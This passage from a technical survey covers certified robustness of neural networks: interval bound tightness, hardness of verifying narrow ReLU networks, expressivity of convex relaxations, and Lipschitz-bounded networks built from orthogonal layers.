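where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ratio is 0.785 for two hidden neurons and only about 0.056 for 500. Quadrupling the width roughly halves it. Wide ReLU networks start out tighter by a factor of about √2, because around half of their neurons are inactive.

Depth reduces tightness more than width does because the losses multiply. For a linear network with L layers whose narrowest inner layer has n neurons, the ratio is at most t(n) raised to the power of L/2, with the exponent rounded down. With seven layers and n = 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002. In untrained convolutional networks, measured tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

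The size of the initial weights doesn't affect tightness, because doubling every weight in a layer doubles the width of both boxes. The initialisation by Shi and colleagues stops the intervals from widening from layer to layer, but it therefore can't make them any tighter.

### What training does to tightness

Interval training has to make up for this loose start. Its loss grows with the size of the IBP box, and gradient descent can shrink that box either by reducing the network's true range or by bringing the box closer to that range. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks, under strong conditions, a very small gradient step to reduce the extra loss that the intervals add to the ordinary loss cannot lower the tightness. Every pair of input and output must have the same tightness, and the true response must change much more slowly, in relative terms, than IBP's estimate of it.

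The measurements on ReLU networks are more direct evidence. The table gives tightness, standard accuracy and certified accuracy for a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT trains on bounds other than intervals, and IBP-R uses intervals only as a weak regulariser.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracies, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracies, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
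| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP training makes the network 800 times as tight as adversarial training does, but standard accuracy is 18 points lower. This is consistent with the sign condition, which severely restricts a nearly exact network.

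Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, which has a tightness of only 0.033, while at 8/255 the two tightest networks do best. The accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so part of the difference may be due to their training setups. But a separate experiment on a three-layer network found a similar pattern. The regularisation that comes with high tightness lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. The common test radius of 2/255, about 0.008, lies between these two values.

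The same study helps explain the success of SABR, which propagates a small box inside the permitted region. The tightness of the trained network depended mainly on the size of this box and hardly on the full radius. On the seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking the box improved both standard and certified accuracy until it was 40% of the full size, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5. A complete verifier can evidently compensate for considerable looseness in the interval bounds.

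### Why trained networks need width

Mao and colleagues use a theorem about compression to argue against choosing narrow networks, even if width makes interval bounds looser at the start. Images have many pixels, but they vary in far fewer independent ways. If data with d coordinates lie in a k-dimensional subspace, a linear network can compress them through a layer of k neurons and reconstruct every point perfectly.

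This compression enlarges boxes. For a randomly oriented subspace and large d, IBP turns a box of radius ε into one with an average radius of about (2/π)k·ε. Even the smallest box that contains the true outputs has a radius of roughly √(2k/π)·ε. With k = 100, these radii are about 64 and 8 times the original. The boxes grow because the perturbed inputs fill all d dimensions, not just the k in which the data vary. A layer with d neurons can pass every coordinate through unchanged, which keeps the box the same size.

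The theorem supports wide layers only indirectly. In its setting, increasing k makes the boxes grow more, and the benefit appears only when the layer is wide enough to stop compressing its input. The theorem also covers only linear layers and randomly chosen subspaces, so the evidence for width is largely experimental.

Mao and colleagues used interval training on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, at ε = 2/255. To see how well each network could fit the training objective, they measured the share of training images that IBP alone could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks should fit the data better. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. They attribute this to deeper networks starting out so loose that training has to regularise them more heavily, which reduces accuracy. The peak may be at a different depth for test images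 or for other training methods.

Width had a different effect. As the seven-layer network grew from half to 16 times its usual width, the certified share of the training images kept rising, though by less and less, and tightness fell gradually. The next table shows standard and certified accuracy on test images, with a complete verifier allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The wide networks are four times the usual width on MNIST and twice the usual width on the other datasets.

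| Setting | Training | Usual width | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83% / 98.10% | 98.86% / 98.23% |
| | SABR | 98.99% / 98.20% | 98.99% / 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% / 93.26% | 97.66% / 93.35% |
| | SABR | 98.82% / 93.38% | 98.48% / 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
| | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
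| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

The wider network had higher certified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points, although Mao and colleagues write that it improved in all settings. Only two of the gains exceed half a point, which is how much retraining with another random seed can change a result, but ten gains in eleven comparisons would be unlikely if width had no effect. The improvement is small compared with what Kaulen and colleagues gained by tuning older methods.

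Width matters much more in narrow networks. For an interval-trained MNIST network with six fully connected hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised standard accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803. The benefit may also be specific to training on intervals. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work on robustness against attacks, which found that wider networks were more accurate on clean inputs but less stable under perturbation.

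Wider networks also take longer to verify. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers, so even the fastest bounding methods need about four times as much arithmetic. A complete verifier may also have more unstable ReLUs to split. Consistent with this, α,β-CROWN timed out more than twice as often on the wider of the two certified CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition.

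### Can a narrow network be hard to verify?

Because wide networks take longer to verify, a designer could instead make the network so narrow that a complete verifier always finishes quickly. This works when every layer has a single neuron. Each layer then either preserves or reverses the order of its inputs, though it may map some of them to the same value. As the input x increases, the network's output f(x) therefore either never decreases or never increases. If x ranges over [0, 1], the outputs are exactly the values between f(0) and f(1), so two evaluations are enough to find the output range.

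Two neurons per layer allow much more complicated functions. The layer 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Stacking another copy of this layer doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so 20 copies produce more than a million. The number of pieces alone doesn't prove that verification is hard, because the pattern is regular and there may be a way to verify the network without checking every piece.

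The usual hardness proofs don't show whether narrow networks are hard to verify, because they turn a logical formula into a network with at least one neuron per variable, so the network gets wider as the formula grows. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, avoid this by storing all the variables in one number. They prove that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer and a single input x in [0, 1], when the query is whether some x makes the output exactly 0.

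### A formula inside one number

The proof represents an assignment of true and false values as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

A ReLU network can't extract binary digits, the more obvious choice, because the first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges leaves room for a continuous function, lead(x), that equals 1 up to x = 1/2, 8x − 3 between 1/2 and 3/4, and 3 from x = 3/4 onwards. Then 4x − lead(x) removes the first digit and moves the others forward. For example, 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4 and lead(7/16) is 1, so the result is 4 · 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which is 0.3 in base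 4.

The network checks the formula clause by clause while carrying two numbers, the code x and a flag p. At the start of each clause, it sets the flag to 3/4 plus a quarter of its old value. It then reads the digits of x in turn and subtracts 3/4 from the flag at the first digit that satisfies the clause. Later digits don't change the flag. The network moves each digit to the end of x after using it, so x has its original value again when the next clause begins.

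For the formula "(A or not B) and (not A or B)", the assignment "A true, B false" gives x = 7/16. In the first clause, the digit for A clears the flag to 0. Moving that digit to the end changes x to 13/16, and moving the digit for B restores 7/16. In the second clause, neither digit clears the flag, so it stays at 3/4. If both variables are true, x is 5/16 and the flag ends at 0. In general, the final flag is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. The calculation needs three neurons per layer, two for the numbers and one for intermediate results.

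This proves NP-completeness at width 3 if x must be a valid code. A verification query, however, covers every real number in [0, 1], and some invalid x might produce 0 by accident. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a test for validity. It uses the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 for 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2,
F(x) = 4x − 3 for 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1,
F(x) = 1 for all other x in [0, 1].

If a number's first digit is 1 or 3, F removes that digit. Otherwise F returns 1, and applying F again still gives 1. After n applications, the result is 0 for the 2ⁿ valid codes of length n and for no other number. For example, F takes 7/16 to 3/4 and then to 0, but it takes 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 1. Because the same two-neuron block can be reused n times, a short description can specify exponentially many points. These points form an early stage of a fractal, which gives the paper its title.

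F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so a ReLU network can only approximate it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over an interval of length ε. This creates false zeros, but all of them lie very close to codes with fewer than n digits. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits with 1s, so the input to the clause check is still close to a valid assignment. A fourth neuron carries the result of the validity test to the end, where the network adds it to the number of unsatisfied clauses. The output is 0 for some x in [0, 1] if the formula has a solution, and at least 1/2 for every x in [0, 1] if it has none.

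A fast algorithm for all width-4 networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction also shows that approximating the smallest output of such a network is NP-hard, so accepting slightly inexact answers doesn't remove the difficulty. The complexity is still open at widths 2 and 3 for inputs in [0, 1], but only at width 2 if the input has to be a valid code.

### Repeating a narrow block

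Some networks run many times, with each output serving as the next input. This happens when a verifier has to follow a machine steered by a neural controller over many control steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez and colleagues, shows that repeating one fixed ReLU block of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers hold the machine's state and its memory, again in base-4 digits. The third is scratch space, and the fourth becomes positive and stays positive once the simulation meets an invalid digit.

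The verification question is whether any starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region within T steps. How hard it is depends on T:

- If the query spells out T as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the query gives T in binary, so that a few extra digits can mean exponentially more steps, the problem is complete for NEXP. This is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and it is strictly larger than NP.
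- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every query correctly.

The paper also proves by this different route that verification is NP-complete for ordinary width-4 networks, in that case with four inputs. It concludes that, in practice, verification becomes harder as the depth or number of steps grows, even when the width is limited. Limiting the depth isn't enough either, since verification is already NP-hard for wide networks with one layer.

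### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems are about the hardest networks of a given width, so they don't contradict the experiments on width. Bournez and colleagues construct their network from a formula, with weights that no training run would produce. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, they set ε to 4⁻²⁴⁶², far below the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. The network also needs hundreds of layers, because it goes through all 10 digits again for each clause.

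Mao and colleagues' interval-trained MNIST network is far wider than four neurons, yet the verifier proved it robust and correct on 98.10% of test images at ε = 0.1. Bournez and colleagues state that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

Bournez and colleagues suggest that the number of unstable neurons and how strongly the network stretches distances may matter more than width. Their construction multiplies distances by 4 each time it removes a digit, so differences in later digits eventually affect the output. A network that never increases distances can't extract digits this way. They expect verifying repeated blocks to become easier under such a limit, but they haven't proved it.

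## Which functions cheap bounds can certify

The sign condition for exact interval bounds restricts a network's weights, but it may not restrict the functions a designer can use, because many different networks compute the same function. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. It does not guarantee that a relaxation that needs little computation can prove the properties of at least one of those networks, which depends on the relaxation.

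Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate the difference with a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)
ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On [−1, 1] the ramp takes values between 0 and 1. For the upper network, IBP subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2]. For the lower network, the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 1], so 1 minus its output also lies in [0, 1], and the final interval is exactly [0, 1]. Each nested ReLU cuts off one end of the range, which stops an overestimate from propagating.

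### Every continuous function, approximately

Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that nested clipping of this kind works for every continuous function, up to a small error. Let f be continuous on a closed and bounded region, and choose a tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a single ReLU network such that, for every box B in the region (a set in which each input ranges over an interval),

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

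where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and IBP(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network. If B is a single point, this is the classical theorem.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. If f runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.2, there are ten slices of height 0.1. Each slice gets its own subnetwork, which outputs 0 where f lies well below the slice and 0.1 where f lies well above it. The sum of the ten outputs approximates f. A clip at the end of each subnetwork keeps the subnetwork's output interval within [0, 0.1], so no slice can add an error greater than its height.

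Suppose f ranges from 0.32 to 0.58 on some box. The two slices below 0.2 are far enough below f that IBP gives them exactly their full height, and the three slices above 0.7 are far enough above f that it gives them exactly 0. The computed interval therefore lies within [0.2, 0.7]. In general, at most two slices at each end cause errors, and these errors total no more than δ.

Each subnetwork consists of bumps, small networks that output 1 on one box of a fine grid and 0 a short distance outside it. The construction uses a separate bump for every grid box, of any size, on which f is high enough. If it used bumps only for the smallest grid cells, a larger box would overlap many of them, and IBP's bounds would include the case where all of them are 0 at once. With ten grid steps per input, each input has 55 possible intervals of at least one step, so a slice may need 55ᵐ bumps for m inputs.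 That is 3,025 bumps for two inputs, and a number more than 1,300 digits long for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The theorem is compatible with the severe limits on nearly exact linear networks because it bounds the absolute error, whereas propagation tightness is a ratio. The tightness may still be close to zero on a box where f varies by much less than δ.

### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

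In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to activations they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off on both sides, as sigmoid and tanh do, or if a network can use it to build a function of that shape. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, and the same formula works for ELU.

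Multiplying the input to such a function by a large number makes the curve almost a step, and the difference between two shifted steps is a bump. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the proof uses thinner slices, of height δ/3, to allow for the extra error. For ReLU networks, this construction also needs fewer neurons per bump, 4m + 2 instead of 10m − 3, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

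A cleverer construction can't remove this difficulty in general. Wang and colleagues study the problem of finding, to within δ, the smallest and largest outputs of a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, answering ½ for both is always accurate enough. For any smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network whose largest output is above ½ + δ if the formula has a solution and at most ½ − δ if it has none.

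Unless P equals NP, no fast method can turn every network into one that approximates it, has nearly exact interval bounds and is small enough to run quickly. If such a method existed, a single run of IBP over the whole input region would give the range of the original network, which would solve 3-SAT. This limit applies even to someone who already has a robust network and only wants to make its robustness provable.

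### What intervals can't capture exactly

The tolerance δ is essential. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that IBP loses precision whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at different points. If a one-input network outputs y at both a and b, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between a and b include y.

The absolute value function equals 1 at both −1 and 1. For any ReLU network that computes it, the IBP output bounds therefore include 1 on some interval strictly inside [−1, 1], where the true values are all below 1. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one such interval is [−½, ½], where IBP gives [0, 1]. The same argument applies to every function of one variable that rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

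Mirman and colleagues use the theorem to construct a dataset of three points, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the others. Regions of radius less than 1 around these points don't touch, yet IBP can't prove correct classification at every radius below 1 for any ReLU network, whatever its size. To classify all these regions correctly, the network's output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, the IBP bounds would then include 0 on some smaller interval, and the proof would fail at any radius large enough to cover that interval.

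They present this as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That is doubtful, because the result requires one network to work at every radius up to the point where the regions meet, while benchmarks fix the radius in advance. At a fixed radius of 0.99, a suitable network for the three points exists by the universal approximation theorem.

Another of their results holds at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points sit at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, IBP can't prove any such network robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, for example, it fails on nine or more points. One hidden layer is always enough to classify the points robustly if IBP doesn't have to prove it. IBP fails because the function has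 to bend at every change of class, and ReLUs that switch on towards the right stay active at every point further right. There they keep widening the interval, even if their slopes cancel in the function. Deeper networks can clip this extra width.

These limits also hold for bounded activations that never decrease, but not for the absolute value, which IBP handles exactly. In preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, replacing ReLU with activations like the absolute value did not make networks easier to train or verify.

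### Tighter relaxations and the maximum of two numbers

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network whose computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box. For functions of one variable, the answers are:

| Relaxation | Functions that never decrease or never increase | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
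|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CROWN and the triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for the same functions in the settled columns, but the triangle relaxation does so for many more of the networks that compute them. A convex function with k bends needs one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, which gives 2ᵏ possible networks. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them, while CROWN with its lower slope fixed at 0 does so for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore lead to better networks, if the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues found can be overcome.

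With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as max(x, y). The obvious network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

On the square where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1. The top edge of the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1. At that corner the ReLU's input is 0 and so is its output, but the triangle allows an output of ½. Writing the function symmetrically, as half of x + y + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), gives the same bound of 3/2.

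Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has a triangle bound that is too high on some square. Any such network has a point on the line x = y near which every ReLU either doesn't switch or switches exactly on that line. On a small enough square around this point, they reduce the network to the form b + cx + dy + a·ReLU(x − y) without loosening its triangle bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound is too high by half the side of the square.

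The failure occurs even though the exact range of max(x, y) over a box is easy to compute. The function never decreases when x or y increases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the range. The result also covers IBP, CROWN and every other relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, because none of them is tighter than the triangle relaxation.

### Relaxing several neurons together

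A multi-neuron relaxation accounts for dependencies between the neurons in a layer. In the example, it can use x ≤ 1, which implies ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y on the square. Adding y gives the exact upper bound of 1. For any network with one hidden layer, a relaxation that covers the whole layer is exact on every box. This is because it replaces the set of possible hidden values with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and a linear output has the same minimum and maximum on both sets.

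More layers break this argument. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small counterexample. For x between −1 and 1, let the hidden values be u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull also contains the direct line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and thus the point (1, ½), which no x produces. If the later layers compute

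2|u − 1| + 2|v − ½|,

the true output is never below 1, but the relaxation allows 0. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the error as large as desired.

Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the entire network. If each jointly relaxed group can include only a fixed fraction of the layers, however close to 100%, Mao and colleagues insert layers that copy their input until no group spans both parts of the counterexample. They conclude that no convex relaxation of this kind is a complete verifier without branching.

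Changing the network can restore exactness. If a network's output y has a true minimum a and maximum b on a given region, Mao and colleagues append the clip

a + ReLU(y − a) − ReLU(y − b),

which leaves every value between a and b unchanged. A relaxation of the whole layer recognises that the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and b − a, so its final bounds are exactly a and b, however loose the earlier ones were. But building the clip requires a and b, which are what the verifier was supposed to find, and the paper acknowledges that the method isn't practical.

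Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the impossibility result for max(x, y), but the two use different standards. The clip gives exact bounds on one chosen region, whereas the impossibility result is about a network that must have exact bounds on every box. For one region, even IBP becomes exact if the two ReLUs are nested:

b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(y − a)).

The function max(x, y) is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations. They are exact on every box for the obvious network that computes it, while no network that computes it makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box.

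Whole-layer relaxations can also reduce branching. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases to find the exact range with a single-neuron relaxation, but only one with a whole-layer relaxation. A verifier that only has to prove a property with some margin may stop much earlier.

### Why existence doesn't settle the accuracy cost

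Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude from their theorem that, because any accurate network is a continuous function, there is another network that is as accurate and about as easy to certify with IBP as the original is with a complete verifier. By their reasoning, if training fails to find it, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

Network size and optimisation may both be large obstacles. The proof gives no useful limit on the size of the network, and the network it constructs is far too big for images. The gains from wider networks suggest that size matters in practice too. Optimisation also falls short. Kaulen and colleagues retuned older methods and found better weights than earlier training runs had.

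The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy on new images. For any finite set of labelled images, including a test set, it guarantees that some network has 100% certified accuracy on that set, provided that perturbation regions of different classes never overlap. Such a network could simply memorise the images, and its accuracy on others might be no better than chance.

Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training with multi-neuron relaxations may be more effective, since these relaxations exclude fewer functions. They report that, so far, researchers have used them only to verify networks after certified training. Multi-neuron relaxations take much more computation than intervals, and tighter bounds have often made training worse.

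## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A designer can avoid computing a relaxation for every input by building a network in which the distance between two outputs is never more than a known factor L times the distance between their inputs. The network's scores on the unperturbed input are then enough to prove robustness.

Most of these networks give guarantees for Euclidean (l2) distance, while networks built from distance neurons suit limits on how much each coordinate changes. The usual Euclidean test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A change of length 36/255 can move one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 36 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each.

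### From a margin to a radius

Let F be a network with one score per class, and suppose that

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

On the input x, class y has the highest score, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin m. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most L·r. For a given movement of the scores, the lead of y over a class j shrinks most if the score of y falls by some amount a, the score of j rises by a, and all others stay the same. The scores have then moved by √2·a and the lead has shrunk by 2a, which is √2 times as much. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the prediction can't change as long as

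r < m / (√2 · L).

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.354. This covers perturbations of size 72/255 ≈ 0.282 but not 108/255 ≈ 0.424.

The whole proof takes one forward pass, because L is the same for every input. By comparison, complete verification of AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network took three days. The certificate also works on inputs whose correct class is unknown, but it then proves only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

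A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but an adversarial change of length 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for l2 guarantees, takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It works with any classifier, but it needs thousands of forward passes per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

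### Why multiplying layer norms usually fails

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU and most other activations have a constant of 1.

This product is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

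Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm lowers the bound to 1 but doesn't make it accurate. In the example, each pair of layers would then shrink every input to a quarter of its length. The certificate would still use a constant of 1, so for one pair it would give only a quarter of the radius that the true constant allows.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 for the linear layers is exact at any depth.

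### Building orthogonal layers

An ordinary gradient step does not keep a weight matrix orthogonal. Most designs therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights W from it in a way that guarantees a norm of at most 1.

**The Cayley transform** starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The weights are

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

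In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2·arctan(a) for any value of a, so gradient descent can change θ freely. However, the method has to invert a matrix each time the weights change. For a convolution, it takes the Fourier transform of the image and the kernel, then inverts one matrix per frequency. With 256 channels and 32 × 32 pixels, those matrices together contain about 36 million complex numbers, whereas an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel has 590,000 real ones.

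**The matrix exponential** uses the same A and computes

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing W gives exp(−A), which is its inverse, so W is orthogonal. In skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), A is a convolution, and the layer applies the first few terms of the series directly to each image. Each layer therefore computes several convolutions, even after training. The software library *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by calculating the combined kernel once per weight update. It also needs three or four terms instead of the original six.

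**Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL)** only rescale the columns of θ, so they need no matrix inverse or series. They divide column i by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. For θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so W has rows (0.71, 0.58) and (0, 0.58). This W doesn't stretch any vector, but it shrinks vectors in one direction to 41% of their length. If θ is already orthogonal, the rescaling changes nothing, and in practice training brings these layers close to orthogonal.

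**Block reflectors (BRO)** take a tall matrix θ with fewer columns than rows and compute

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves every vector perpendicular to it unchanged. The matrix to invert is small, with only as many rows as θ has columns. For convolutions, the method again works at each frequency. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that the complex arithmetic in BRONet, a network of such layers, uses about as much memory and computation as 64-bit numbers, so it loses the speed advantage of processors built for 16-bit numbers.

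| Construction, for convolutions | Extra work in training | Extra work after training |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Fourier transforms, one inverse per frequency | Fourier transforms |
| Exponential (SOC) | Several convolutions instead of one | The same, unless the kernel is stored |
| AOL | One product θᵀθ and its row sums | None |
| Block reflectors | Fourier transforms, one small inverse per frequency | Fourier transforms |

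Fully connected layers need no extra computation after training, because the finished matrix can be stored. Exactly orthogonal convolutions also add little time when implemented carefully. The default layer in Orthogonium, which builds an explicit kernel, took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet.

### When the constant is wrong

The proof consists of dividing by L, so an error in L invalidates every certificate without any visible sign. Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function was missing a factor of 1/√2, which gave it a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten layers with this activation could overstate the certified radius by a factor of 32.

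The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, poses another risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the certified radius. If the estimate is 0.9 for each of 20 layers whose norm is really 1, the certified radius is about eight times too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis of published certification code that exposed flaws of this kind. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified.

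### Why ReLU loses too much

Orthogonal weights preserve length, but the activation function between them may not. For example, the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value |x|. Its first layer has the weights 1 and −1 and its second has the weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. The product of the two norms is 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. Dividing both layers by √2 gives a network that is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz (to have a constant of at most 1) but computes |x|/2. Its margins, and therefore its certified radii, are half what they would be for |x|.

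Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove a limit on networks with one output whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1. If the activation acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do, then the output's gradient can have length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is a linear function. No choice of weights therefore lets such a network represent the absolute value, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but isn't linear.

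As the gradient passes backwards through the layers, every inactive ReLU sets its part of the gradient to zero. The remaining layers can't restore the lost length, because their norms are at most 1. A ReLU network can therefore keep a gradient of length 1 only if every neuron that affects the output is active, which makes the network linear.

MaxMin, the repair that Anil and colleagues propose, groups the neurons into pairs and outputs the larger value of each pair first and the smaller one second. It only reorders numbers, so it loses no gradient. The absolute value now works with weights of norm 1:

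1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

The absolute value works equally well as the activation. The larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2, so a network can rotate each pair by 45 degrees, take the absolute value of one coordinate and rotate back. The result is MaxMin, and both rotations are orthogonal.

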